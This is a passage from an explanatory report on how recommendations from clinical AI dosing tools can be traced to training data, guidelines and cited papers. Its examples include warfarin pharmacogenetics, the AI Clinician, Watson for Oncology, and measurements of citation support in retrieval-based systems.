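Those doctors could open every record behind their decision. A trained model doesn't look up similar patients to produce its output, although they look like the reason for it when they appear next to it. If the developer changes the distance measure to give more weight to creatinine, the screen will show different patients but the recommended dose will stay the same. A developer can reduce this problem by measuring distance with the numbers the network computes for each patient, so that the screen shows patients the model processes similarly. Even then, comparing those patients' outcomes can mislead because their treatments weren't assigned at random. Sicker patients tend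 to get more of a drug and also to die more often.

Influence estimates come closest to a real link. The influence of a past patient is the amount by which a recommendation would change if the developer removed that patient and retrained the model. In 2017, Koh and Liang adapted a formula from statistics that estimates this without any retraining:

$$\Delta f(x)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(x,\hat\theta)^{\mathsf T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

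Here $f(x,\hat\theta)$ is the dose that a model with fitted parameters $\hat\theta$ recommends for the new patient $x$, $L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the model's error on the past patient $z$, and $n$ is the number of past patients. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor measures how sensitive the error on patient $z$ is to each parameter. $H$ is the curvature of the average error, which measures how strongly the past patients as a group constrain the parameters. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ converts the sensitivity into a change in the parameters, and the remaining gradient converts that into a change in the dose.

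A very crude model might give everyone the average warfarin dose of ten past patients, 5 mg a day. Suppose one of the ten took 14 mg. With squared error, the formula estimates that removing this patient would lower the recommendation by (14 − 5)/10 = 0.9 mg, to 4.1 mg. Actually removing the patient leaves 36 mg among nine people, or 4.0 mg each, which is close to the estimate.

The formula is less reliable for neural networks because it assumes that training reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped error surface. Developers often stop training early, and the surface has many flat directions. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in 2021 that the estimates for deep networks were fragile and varied with the network's size and training settings. $H$ also has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters, so programs have to approximate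 it. Nearly identical patients also obscure each other's influence, just as overlapping sources can in the removal test on Decision2Care.

Even a perfect estimate of each record's influence would be of little use at the bedside, where nobody can act on knowing that patient 4,112's record raised the recommended dose by 0.02 mg. The estimate is more useful to the developer, who can check the most influential records for errors.

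### Warfarin and the variants nobody tested for

The right dose of warfarin varies widely between people. Too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots. Clinicians monitor its effect with the INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots, and usually aim for 2 to 3. Two genes account for much of the variation in dose. CYP2C9 makes the enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and VKORC1 makes the protein that warfarin blocks.

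*Use of pharmacogenetic and clinical factors* (2008) presented one of the two best-known warfarin dosing equations, called the Gage algorithm after the paper's first author. It used data from 1,015 patients to estimate how much each factor changes the dose. Each copy of a VKORC1 variant lowers the dose by 28%, each copy of CYP2C9 variant 3 by 33% and each copy of CYP2C9 variant 2 by 19%. The equation also accounts for age, body size, smoking, race and other drugs. If a patient would otherwise need 5 mg a day but has one copy of the VKORC1 variant and one of CYP2C9 variant 3, the recommended dose is 5 × 0.72 × 0.67 = 2.4 mg a day. The equation explained 53–54% of the variation in dose, compared with 17–22% for an equation without genetic factors. The other well-known equation, from *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009), used data from 4,043 patients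 from what the paper's abstract calls a broad population base.

The COAG trial then tested whether genetic dosing helped patients. Kimmel, French and colleagues (2013), in *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing*, randomly assigned 1,015 people to five days of dosing with or without genetic data. Neither the patients nor their clinicians knew the dose. Over the first four weeks, patients' INR was in range 45.2% of the time with genetic data and 45.4% without.

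That average hid a difference by race:

| Patients | Time in range with genetic data | Without | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 35.2% | 43.5% | −8.3 points (P = 0.01) |
| Not Black | 48.8% | 46.1% | +2.8 points (P = 0.15) |

Black patients whose dose was based on the genetic algorithm also took longer to reach the target range and were more likely to have an INR above it, which raises the risk of bleeding. The trial was too small to show whether more of them bled. Kimmel and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but they had planned the comparison beforehand and expected a difference by race.

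The algorithm in the trial used only variants 2 and 3 of CYP2C9, plus VKORC1. *Cardiovascular precision medicine* reports that such algorithms omit CYP2C9 variants 5, 6, 8 and 11 and the variant rs12777823. These omissions make the algorithms much less useful for patients of African ancestry.

Incomplete genetic data could do worse than none, probably because of how the algorithm treats a negative test. The clinical equation doses a patient for the average of similar people, including those with variants that slow the drug's breakdown. The genetic equation treats the absence of variants 2 and 3 as evidence of a normal enzyme and raises the dose. Suppose a woman would need 5 mg a day with a normal enzyme, but she carries variant 8, and it lowers her requirement by 19%, as variant 2 does. She needs 4.05 mg but gets 5 mg, which is 23% too much, even though the laboratory result and the arithmetic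 are both correct.

A clinician could have found warning signs before the trial. The list of variants in the algorithm was public, and Kimmel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that genetic algorithms performed less well in Black patients. The previous trials they discuss included only three Black participants in total. The equation had a term for race, which may have reassured people, but it adjusted the dose by the same percentage for everyone in a group, so it couldn't show which of them carried an untested variant.

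Two other large trials had better results. EU-PACT enrolled 455 patients, 98% of them white, and GIFT enrolled 1,597, 91% white, according to *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress*. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* argues that COAG may have failed partly because 27% of its patients were African American and the algorithm left out variants that are important in that group. This is plausible, but the trials also differed in other ways. EU-PACT compared genetic dosing with a fixed dose, which is easier to outperform, and GIFT used genetic guidance for eleven days and tested an additional gene.

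*Cardiovascular precision medicine* notes that the Gage algorithm incorporates variants 5 and 6, but the version in COAG did not. No one would have known this from the algorithm's name alone. A screen that shows "Gage algorithm" should also list the variants the laboratory tested for.

### The AI Clinician and the problem of few patients

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, can make blood pressure collapse. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In a 2018 *Nature Medicine* paper, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, a system that learned doses from the records of intensive care patients. It used reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the sequence of choices with the best eventual outcome.

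The system divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, such as blood pressure and creatinine. A clustering algorithm then sorted the blocks into 750 groups, or states, so that blocks in the same state had similar values. Komorowski and colleagues split the fluid doses into five levels and the vasopressor doses into five, which gave 25 possible actions. For every state and action, the software counted which states patients moved to next. Survival earned 100 points and death cost 100. From these counts, it calculated the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

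$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[r(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

$P$ is the share of past cases that moved to state $s'$, $r$ is the reward (zero until the end of the stay), and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The recommended action is the one with the highest value.

This makes the AI Clinician easier to trace than a neural network. Each recommendation can be traced to one cell of a table, and anyone with the original records could list the past blocks that the software counted in that cell. The cell's value also depends on the states that come afterwards, and through them on most of the other patients.

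Some cells contain very little data. The developers trained the system on about 80% of 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital. At 18 blocks each, that is at most 246,000 blocks, or 328 per state. With 25 possible actions in each state, the average cell has about 13 blocks. Doctors choose some doses more often than others, so cells for common doses have many more blocks and cells for unusual ones have far fewer. One patient can also supply several blocks to the same cell. The developers removed the worst cases by excluding actions that doctors had rarely taken in a given state, but a recommendation could still depend on a few patients. A doctor would want to know how many patients are in the cell, and that number would fit on the screen.

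Testing the system on old records is limited by the same shortage. Only patients whose doctors happened to choose the recommended doses show what those doses do. If doctors matched the system in 70% of blocks, only about 16 patients in 10,000 would have matching doses in all 18 (0.7¹⁸). Gottesman and colleagues raised this problem in their 2018 and 2019 papers on reinforcement learning in healthcare. They also raised the problem of hidden causes, where a doctor may give more vasopressor because of something visible at the bedside that is never recorded. The 2018 study of the system found that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the recommendations. That may mean the recommendations were good, or that the patients whose doses were easy to agree on were less ill.

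Jeter, Josef and colleagues looked at individual patients in 2019 and questioned whether the suggested treatment made clinical sense. In 2021, Jia, Lawton and colleagues highlighted large, sudden changes in the recommended vasopressor dose, which can be dangerous in themselves. A system that treats each four-hour block as a fresh state can easily produce these changes, because a small change in blood pressure may move the patient into another cluster.

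Some of the original developers studied the system's safety with Festor and colleagues in 2022. They defined four hazardous kinds of dosing decision and compared how often the AI Clinician and the doctors in the records made them. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous recommendations in three of the four, and the difference in the fourth was not significant. They then changed the reward to penalise unsafe choices and trained a new version, which was safer and performed no worse. This is useful evidence that the system avoids some known mistakes, but it doesn't show that its doses save lives. Doctors have since seen its advice in experiments, and it remains a research system. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned patients to treatment by its recommendations.

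### Training patients who may not exist

In July 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents about Watson for Oncology, a product that recommended cancer treatments. According to the documents, IBM and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, had trained it on hypothetical patients, unlike the AI Clinician, which learned from real ones. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and a few specialists for each disease supplied the preferred treatments. The documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one example, a man with lung cancer was already bleeding, and the software suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this case was part of a test and did not involve a real patient.

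IBM replied that it had improved the product in response to new evidence and feedback from hospitals, with 11 software releases in the preceding year, and had added national guidelines for several cancers. In 2022, it agreed to sell much of its health data business.

Invented cases can cover rare combinations without exposing anyone's records, but they don't include outcomes from real patients. A recommendation from Watson could be traced, at best, to what a small group of doctors at one hospital would have done. Ross and Swetlitz had reported in 2017 that this training determined the recommendations, even though the product also showed supporting papers. A hospital abroad that knew this might still have bought the software, but as a second opinion from New York rather than a summary of the world's evidence.

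Sometimes nobody knows whether the patients behind a prediction model were real. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two popular datasets, on stroke and diabetes, from Kaggle, a Google-owned data-sharing website. They found 125 peer-reviewed studies (124 in the preprint) that had built prediction models from them. Neither dataset came with information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. According to Gibson's university, QUT (2026), the datasets scored 0 out of 9 on the provenance items of TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction models.

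Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes suspicious data, with thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, which is unusual in real hospital records. Several papers named a source for the stroke data, but the sources differed. Two referred to clinics in Bangladesh, another to clinical volunteers, and another to health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. When Gibson and the statistician Adrian Barnett questioned one paper, an author defended the dataset by citing 25 other articles that had used it.

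These models predict who will have a stroke or diabetes and do not calculate doses, but a risk estimate can lead directly to a prescription. Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models were in clinical use, and 86 review articles cited the studies. A clinician who followed a citation to one of those reviews would find a respectable source with no sign of the problem. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that no policy documents cited the studies. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the papers. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on users to report where data come from, and that such datasets are for benchmarking and development, not for medical decisions.

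### Knowledge in a language model's weights

A language model's parameters, or weights, hold no links to the documents it learned from, as Neves and colleagues pointed out. A model can still write a citation from memory, but it produces the citation as it does any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next.

This works much better for facts than for references. Thousands of documents mention that warfarin can cause bleeding, and training on each of them adjusts the model's parameters in the same direction. A paper's identification number in PubMed, the main index of medical research, is arbitrary and appears in few places, so the model has little to learn it from. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on rare nerve and muscle diseases, instructing them to cite a PubMed number for every claim. Only 15.3% of the best model's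 numbers led to a relevant paper, and 78.9% led to real papers in unrelated fields. PubMed has numbered tens of millions of records roughly in sequence, so even an invented number will usually match a real record. Newer models may remember more references, but a correct reference from memory still would not show that the model learned the claim from that paper.

When the training text is public, a program can search it. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in the training data that match an output of the institute's OLMo models word for word. A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that the model relied on it. A common phrase such as "once every 24 hours" will also match an enormous number of documents. Most companies do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot run even this search on their models.

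Researchers can instead look for the effects of the training text in a model's behaviour. Sato, Ueda and colleagues did this in October 2026 with about 880,000 drug recommendations from five language models, according to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026) from JST, the Japanese agency that funded the work. They wrote 177,120 fictional cases, each with a disease and an active ingredient, and asked the models for up to three products approved in the United States. On average, 5.5 products contained the ingredient, so an even split would have given each about 18% of first choices, but one product got 97.5%.

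Loading Dose AI's *Ten AI uses in anesthesia. Two are ready for cautious use* (2026) reports that the models strongly favoured the original brand over generic versions, with an odds ratio of 20.5. The models also largely agreed with one another, so a clinician who asks a second model for confirmation will probably get the same brand. That agreement is weak evidence if both models learned from similar text. When the researchers asked for the lowest-cost option, the first choice changed in 62.6% of comparisons, usually to a generic, but the answers still clustered on a few products.

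Ueda told Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, that the favoured products were mostly brand names, were highly visible in Google searches and had their own Wikipedia pages. This suggests that the models name whatever appears most often in their training text. It is only a correlation, though, and nobody can identify the web pages responsible by inspecting the models' parameters. The harm is probably more financial than medical, since the ingredient was fixed. Wanjek reports a projected increase of $55.6 million a year in the cost of the prescriptions studied, about eleven times the original total, but the projection doesn't account for pharmacists often substituting a generic.

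### Datasheets and model cards

If nobody can link an output to its training records, the developer can still document those records as a whole. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which record who collected the data, from whom, how and for what purpose. Soon after, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe what a model is for, how well it performs in different groups and where it fails.

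*Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) adapts datasheets and model cards for clinical text. The datasheet has mandatory fields for the data's sources and time span, the population covered, the inclusion criteria, how people assigned labels, and missing values. The model card adds the intended user, known errors and a plan for updates. A third document uses the PROV vocabulary to link each version of the model to the dataset and code used to produce it. Each file gets a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so a hospital can check that the model it received is the one the developer tested.

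Filling in a few of these fields for the tools above gives an idea of what they would have revealed:

| Field | Tool or dataset | Accurate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Watson for Oncology | Hypothetical patients devised with doctors at one cancer centre |
| Inclusion criteria | Kaggle stroke data | Unknown |
| Population coverage | AI Clinician | Intensive care patients at one Boston hospital |
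| Results by group | Warfarin algorithm in COAG | Less accurate in Black patients |
| Known errors | Warfarin algorithm in COAG | Treats carriers of untested variants as normal |

These documents depend on the honesty of whoever fills them in. Regulators now require developers of some tools to disclose part of this information, but a complete form can still be wrong. Researchers who named conflicting origins for the same stroke data could have copied those claims into a datasheet, and a hash would have confirmed only that the file was unchanged. Imanov and colleagues tested their templates on 498,000 synthetic notes, whose origins are all known, and they caution that models need validation on real clinical data. Real hospital records are messier, and privacy rules often prevent outsiders from checking them.

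A card in a manual is also easy to ignore, but software could automatically check each patient against it. For example, if a Black patient has been tested only for variants 2 and 3, the warfarin program could print a note next to the dose saying that other variants common in people of African ancestry may lower the dose the patient needs.

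## Tracing a recommendation to guidelines, drug labels and papers

Nobody can trace a dose through a language model's parameters to the texts the model learned from. Retrieval-augmented generation avoids this problem by giving the model documents to answer from. The software records which passages it supplied, so it can link the answer to them, but the quality of the link depends on several steps the clinician never sees.

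### One dosing question, step by step

Suppose the 78-year-old woman with the bloodstream infection, whose creatinine clearance is 27 mL/min, develops a blood clot in her leg. Her doctor asks a tool for the dose of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner. The standard treatment dose on the US label is 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours, but patients with a clearance below 30 mL/min should have it only once a day. She weighs 60 kg, so she needs 60 mg a day. The standard schedule would give her 120 mg a day, which could make her bleed.

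Before the doctor asks a question, the software splits the label and thousands of other documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words each. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes this as the most common set-up. If a careless split puts the words "creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min" at the end of one passage and the table of doses at the start of the next, the second passage gives a once-daily dose but leaves out which patients it is for.

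The software first has to interpret the doctor's question. Alu and Oluwadare, whose design for an auditable system covers each of these steps, give the example of "MS", which can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. On a prescription, it can also mean morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate. Their design maps the doctor's words to SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms, before any search begins.

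The search itself compares lists of numbers. A model turns each passage into a list called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and does the same with the question. A common measure of how close the two lists are is

$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

where $q$ is the question's list and $d$ the passage's. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The label's general dosing passage and its kidney passage are both about enoxaparin doses, so they might score 0.84 and 0.82. The search does not work out that 27 is below 30. If the doctor types only "creatinine 1.6" and never mentions kidneys, the general passage may well come out on top. Many systems add an ordinary keyword search, which is better at telling enoxaparin from edoxaban, another blood thinner.

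A second model then ranks the results by scoring each passage together with the question, which is slower but more accurate than comparing embeddings. The software keeps the best few. If it keeps three and the kidney passage ranks fourth, the language model never receives that passage, and the tool recommends 60 mg every 12 hours with a citation to the general dosing passage. The citation is real and the cited passage agrees with the answer, but the dose is twice what she should get.

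Next, the software puts the chosen passages into the model's prompt, usually numbered and with an instruction to answer only from them. The model writes its answer word by word. The passages strongly affect what it writes, but so does its training.

The last step attaches a citation to each claim. In some systems the model adds passage numbers as it writes. In others a separate program finds the closest passage for each finished sentence. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method used in AMIE, Google's research system for medical consultations. The software builds a template from the guidelines it has retrieved, and the model can only fill in that template, with references for each item of the treatment plan. A template like this can stop a model from citing a document it never received, but the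 cited document still may not support the claim.

### What a usable link contains

In the enoxaparin answer, a link to the whole label would send the doctor to several dozen pages. A usable link opens the passage with the once-daily dose and shows the condition that goes with it. It also identifies the version of the label that the software read, because a doctor who opens the label after a revision may find different text. It also gives the dates when the publisher last revised the label and when the software last checked for a newer version.

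Alu and Oluwadare would store most of this with every item in the system's collection: the authors, the publication date, the type of source, the exact section and version, and a grade for the strength of the evidence. This isn't technically difficult, but a developer has to collect the information before splitting the documents, because a passage that has lost its section heading and version number is hard to match to its source again.

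Vague references take a long time to trace. When Ahmed and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about rare nerve and muscle diseases without telling it to cite anything, it produced 89 references that gave only an author and a year. One of them, "Wolfe et al., 2016", matched more than 600 papers in PubMed. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that finding the right paper takes two to five minutes per claim, so an answer with ten claims could take up to 50 minutes, which is too long for a ward round.

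### Evidence in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores evidence as separate facts instead of passages. Each fact connects two things, such as a drug and a disease, and the connection (called an edge) can record the number of the paper the fact came from. For enoxaparin, an edge could connect the drug to "1 mg/kg once daily" and hold the condition "creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min" along with the label's version. A program can then check whether a clearance of 27 mL/min is below 30, which a similarity search can't do.

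Ahmed and colleagues built a graph of 6,316 edges for six rare nerve and muscle diseases. A core of 101 edges came from curated references, and software extracted the rest from PubMed records. Some edges include ages. For example, the graph records that boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lose the ability to walk between the ages of about 9 and 13.

The researchers had already shown that models cite badly from memory. To test whether the graph helped, they had GPT-4.1 answer 36 scenarios in three ways: from memory, from the text of guidelines and abstracts, and from facts in the graph. The scenarios concerned pairs of easily confused diseases, and the answers included diagnoses and reasons for treatment. The same model wrote every answer, so differences should come from the evidence it received.

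| What the model received | Expected clinical points covered | Claims with a verifiable PubMed number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.3% | 0% |
| Text of guidelines and abstracts | 68.8% | 0% |
| Facts from the graph | 71.7% | 37.2% |

The differences in coverage could be due to chance, but the difference in citations is clearly real. Three neurologists also rated the graph's answers as easier to verify.

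The experiment by Ahmed and colleagues shows that identifiers have to stay attached to the text all the way into the prompt. It doesn't support their conclusion that traceability requires graph structure and not just access to documents, because the text in the second condition came without PubMed numbers, so the model had none to copy. A developer can put the number at the top of every passage, and commercial tools that answer from documents already cite their papers. A graph has the advantage of making identifiers hard to leave out, but a carefully built document system can keep them too.

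The paper combines the two columns into a score, the Provenance Gap:

$$\text{gap}=\max\left(0,\ \text{coverage}-\text{share of claims cited}\times\text{reliability of citations}\right)$$

With a reliability of 0.97, the averages for the graph give a gap of 0.717 − 0.372 × 0.97 = 0.356. The paper's figure is 0.366 because it calculates the gap for each scenario before averaging. The model working from memory had a gap of 0.743, so the graph roughly halved it. However, the gap can also shrink without any improvement in citations. The model with plain documents had a gap of 0.688, lower than the model working from memory, only because it covered fewer clinical points. Neither model produced a usable citation.

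In the graph's answers, 63% of claims had no citation. Ahmed and colleagues count these claims as verifiable because the software stores the full list of facts behind each answer. That list drew on 199 papers per scenario on average. An auditor could work through it in an afternoon, but a clinician who doubts one sentence would not have time. Databases have the same problem when they list every record involved in a result without showing which ones were enough to produce it.

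The graph's most important weakness for dosing is in treatment details, which include doses. Ahmed and colleagues found that what was truly missing from the graph was mostly treatment specifics that appear only in full-text articles. On the disease pair with the most treatment questions, the model covered 65.9% of the expected points with the graph and 77.1% from memory. Drug labels would suit a graph better than research papers do, because their dosing tables already have rows and conditions that a program can copy. A sensible dosing tool might keep labels in a graph and everything else as passages.

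### Citation support, precision and recall

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Displayed citations often show only whether the source exists, and not always reliably. Researchers use the term "citation support" to mean that the cited passage states or implies the claim attached to it.

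Two measures summarise citation support over a whole answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang proposed versions of them in 2023 for AI search engines:

$$\text{citation precision}=\frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{claims that their citations fully support}}{\text{all claims that need a source}}$$

An invented answer to the enoxaparin question might contain these five claims:

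| Claim | Sources cited | Citations | Supporting citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 mL/min, give 1 mg/kg once a day | Label, kidney section; a review of leg clots that omits kidneys | 2 | 1 |
| The usual schedule is every 12 hours | Label, dosing section; hospital guideline | 2 | 2 |
| Weak kidneys slow the drug's removal | Label, pharmacology section | 1 | 1 |
| Bleeding is more common after 75 | A trial in patients under 65 | 1 | 0 |
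| Check her blood count regularly | None | 0 | 0 |

Four of the six citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 60%. Developers need to report both, because a tool that cited only the label's kidney section, for the first claim, would have 100% precision but only 20% recall.

Both measures also weight all claims equally. An answer with an unsupported dose can score the same as one with an unsupported remark about side effects, though only the unsupported dose is likely to harm a patient. For a dosing tool, counting only the claims that contain a dose, an interval or a condition for changing them would be more informative.

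The standard for counting a claim as supported matters as much as the formula. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model compare 200 claims from their system with the abstracts the system cited. Their paper's own abstract reports 99% agreement, but this includes every claim that the cited abstract did not contradict. Only 53% of the claims followed from the cited abstract. For another 46%, the cited abstract was on the right topic but did not state the claim. By the looser standard, all six citations in the enoxaparin answer might pass, including the trial whose patients were too young to provide evidence about bleeding after age 75.

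The true figure is probably higher than 53%, because the full papers may support some claims that their abstracts don't mention. However, GPT-4.1 both wrote the answers and judged them, which may have inflated the figure. One of the two contradictions it found was numerical. The system's answer gave the share of patients with a certain antibody as 6%, but the paper it cited reported 4.2%. This hardly matters in a rare-disease summary, but the same relative error in a dose would be a 43% overdose.

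### Whether the tool used the source

When software adds a citation after the model has answered, a clinician can check the dose against the cited source but can't trace where the model got it. The clinician also can't tell from the screen whether a citation was added this way.

A developer can check whether the model takes the dose from the retrieved label by editing the label. If the developer changes it to read 0.5 mg/kg and the tool now recommends 30 mg, the model is taking the dose from the label. If the tool still recommends 60 mg, the dose is coming from somewhere else, most likely from training. This test is similar to the removal test on Decision2Care, and it works even when two passages contain the same information, provided the developer edits both.

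Ahmed and colleagues report that their system resisted 80% of the errors they planted in a test. This is reassuring for the patient, but a model can resist a false fact only by drawing on other information, whether from the rest of the graph or from its training. Resisting errors therefore conflicts with relying strictly on the sources, and a developer who advertises both should explain which one takes priority.

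Alu and Oluwadare want the model to reason only over verified documents, but they have not tested whether a model would do so. An instruction in the prompt doesn't enforce this restriction, and the editing test would be a good way to measure how well the instruction works.

The difference matters most when the dose on a label changes. A tool that reads the dose from the label will change its recommendation as soon as the new version is in the collection, but one that gets the dose from training and looks for a citation afterwards will keep recommending the old dose while linking to a label that gives the new one.

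### Measurements of citation support

SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tests whether the sources a model cites support its medical answers. The program writes questions like those people post on medical forums, collects the model's answers and sources, splits each answer into statements, and checks each statement against the sources. According to Ahmed and colleagues, between 50% and 90% of responses lacked support from the sources they cited.

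That range is for whole responses, which fail if even one statement is unsupported. If each statement had a 95% chance of being supported, a response with ten statements would pass only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A high failure rate can therefore occur even when most individual statements have good sources. Whether the strict count is fair depends on which statement failed.

The researchers had described an earlier round of the same work for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. That round covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Four of the models invented a significant share of their web addresses. The fifth, which searched the web before answering, did not have this problem. Retrieval thus solves the problem of nonexistent sources, but *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that SourceCheckup found even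 retrieval-based models with valid links gave answers that their sources didn't fully support.

Those models are now old. Ekenci and Altan (2026) report a more recent measurement in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*. The two urologists asked ChatGPT-4o 61 questions in December 2024 and asked ChatGPT-5.6 Luna the same questions in August 2026. After each answer, they asked for references and judged whether each source supported the claims it was cited for.

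| | December 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate answers | 86.9% | 93.4% |
| High-quality sources | 77.4% | 96.9% |
| Sources that fully supported their claims | 80.1% | 86.4% |

The newer model cited much better sources, but it improved less at matching them to its claims, and that improvement was of borderline statistical significance. Only six sources in 2026 gave no support at all. Most of the sources that fell short supported only part of a claim or addressed only its general topic.

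These figures count sources, while SourceCheckup's much worse figures count responses. If 86.4% of sources give full support and failures are independent, an answer with four sources has a 44% chance of including at least one that doesn't give full support, which is not far below the bottom of SourceCheckup's range. The questions were also ones that patients ask, and none required a dose for a particular person. One of the answers that were still misleading in 2026 described a wider role for radiotherapy than current guidelines do.

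The urologists asked ChatGPT for references only after it had answered, so they measured how well it finds sources for what it has already written, not where its answers came from. The reviewers also knew which version they were grading, and they judged web pages by their content on the day of the review, which may have differed from what the model had found.

Checking citations by hand is slow, and developers would like language models to do it. Ahmed and colleagues found that models acting as judges rated invented citations as valid when they had no way to look them up. A judge needs the source text, as in SourceCheckup. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for also validating, tracing and correcting each individual fact in a long answer. For the enoxaparin question, this would mean checking the dose, the interval and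 the clearance limit separately, so that a wrong interval isn't missed because the dose per kilogram is correct.

### Tests on drugs and doses

Checking how well citations support answers to general medical questions reveals fairly little about doses, where one wrong digit can do harm. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison study of OpenEvidence, Jessica Bergsbaken, Paije Wilson and colleagues reviewed earlier research on the tool and asked it their own questions about drug treatment. Their paper appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy* on practical uses of AI.

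Some of the errors they found are easier for a clinician to catch than others. A pharmacist can check the dangerously high dose of the heart drug against its label in under a minute. The answer about managing a miscarriage summarised research that didn't apply to the question, and a clinician would have to open the study and see which patients were in it to notice. Bergsbaken advises using AI tools "in tandem with other resources", according to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy.

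OpenEvidence then released three new models for US clinicians in September 2026, and its Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). The Wisconsin errors may no longer occur, but the exam score can't confirm this because multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model has summarised a cited study correctly.

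Studies that compare OpenEvidence with general-purpose models disagree. *Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which general models did better at every stage, and another in which reviewers rated OpenEvidence more accurate, better sourced and easier to verify.

The clearest evidence on how references affect answers to drug questions comes from RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions that Liévin and colleagues drew from the official drug references of the United States and Britain. Pharmacists validated the questions and sorted them by difficulty. AMIE and primary care doctors answered them with and without references. When references were allowed, the doctors received the relevant drug labels, while AMIE had to search for the information itself.

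| Questions | Who answered | Without references | With references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (282) | Doctors | 46.6% | 67.4% |
| | AMIE | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| Harder (318) | Doctors | 41.5% | 47.8% |
| | AMIE | 50.6% | 57.9% |

On the easier questions, references raised the scores of both people and models by about 21 percentage points, which is a strong argument for giving them the source. On the harder questions, the gain was only 6 or 7 points. Doctors with the correct label in front of them still got more than half of the harder questions wrong, even though the questions came from this kind of material.

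So a doctor can have a link to the right document and still not find or understand the answer. The doctors had whole drug labels, and a link to the exact passage might have helped them more, though perhaps not with questions that require combining two sections or applying a rule to an unusual patient. AMIE was significantly better than the doctors only on the harder questions. Newer models would probably score higher, but that would not change the doctors' results.

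The same paper tested treatment plans for 100 simulated patients, whom AMIE and 21 primary care doctors each saw three times by text chat. Specialists judged that AMIE supported its treatments with an explicit guideline reference in 100% of cases, compared with 86–92% for the doctors. But they judged that its treatments followed the guidelines in 91% of cases at the first visit and 97% at the third. So in several cases, AMIE cited a guideline for a treatment that didn't match the guidance well enough.

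Doximity's dose comparison, released in October 2026, covers accuracy but not sources. Hughes describes it as the company's latest attempt to stand out as large AI companies move into healthcare. Landi (2026), in *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*, likewise presents the tool, DoseCheck, as part of how Doximity competes. More than 190 health systems had bought the company's AI products by November, up from 165 in the previous quarter. Because Doximity sells one of the products it compared, there is reason to test them independently. Pharmacists are well placed to do this because they can look up the correct doses themselves.

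### True links that mislead

A link can be real, lead to the right passage and support the claim, and still steer a clinician wrong.

The document may be out of date. Before 2011, the US label for citalopram, an antidepressant, allowed up to 40 mg a day for older patients who had not responded to less. The US Food and Drug Administration then found that high doses can disturb the heart's rhythm, and since 2012 the limit for people over 60 has been 20 mg a day. A tool with the old label in its collection could recommend 40 mg for the 78-year-old woman and cite a passage that supports that dose.

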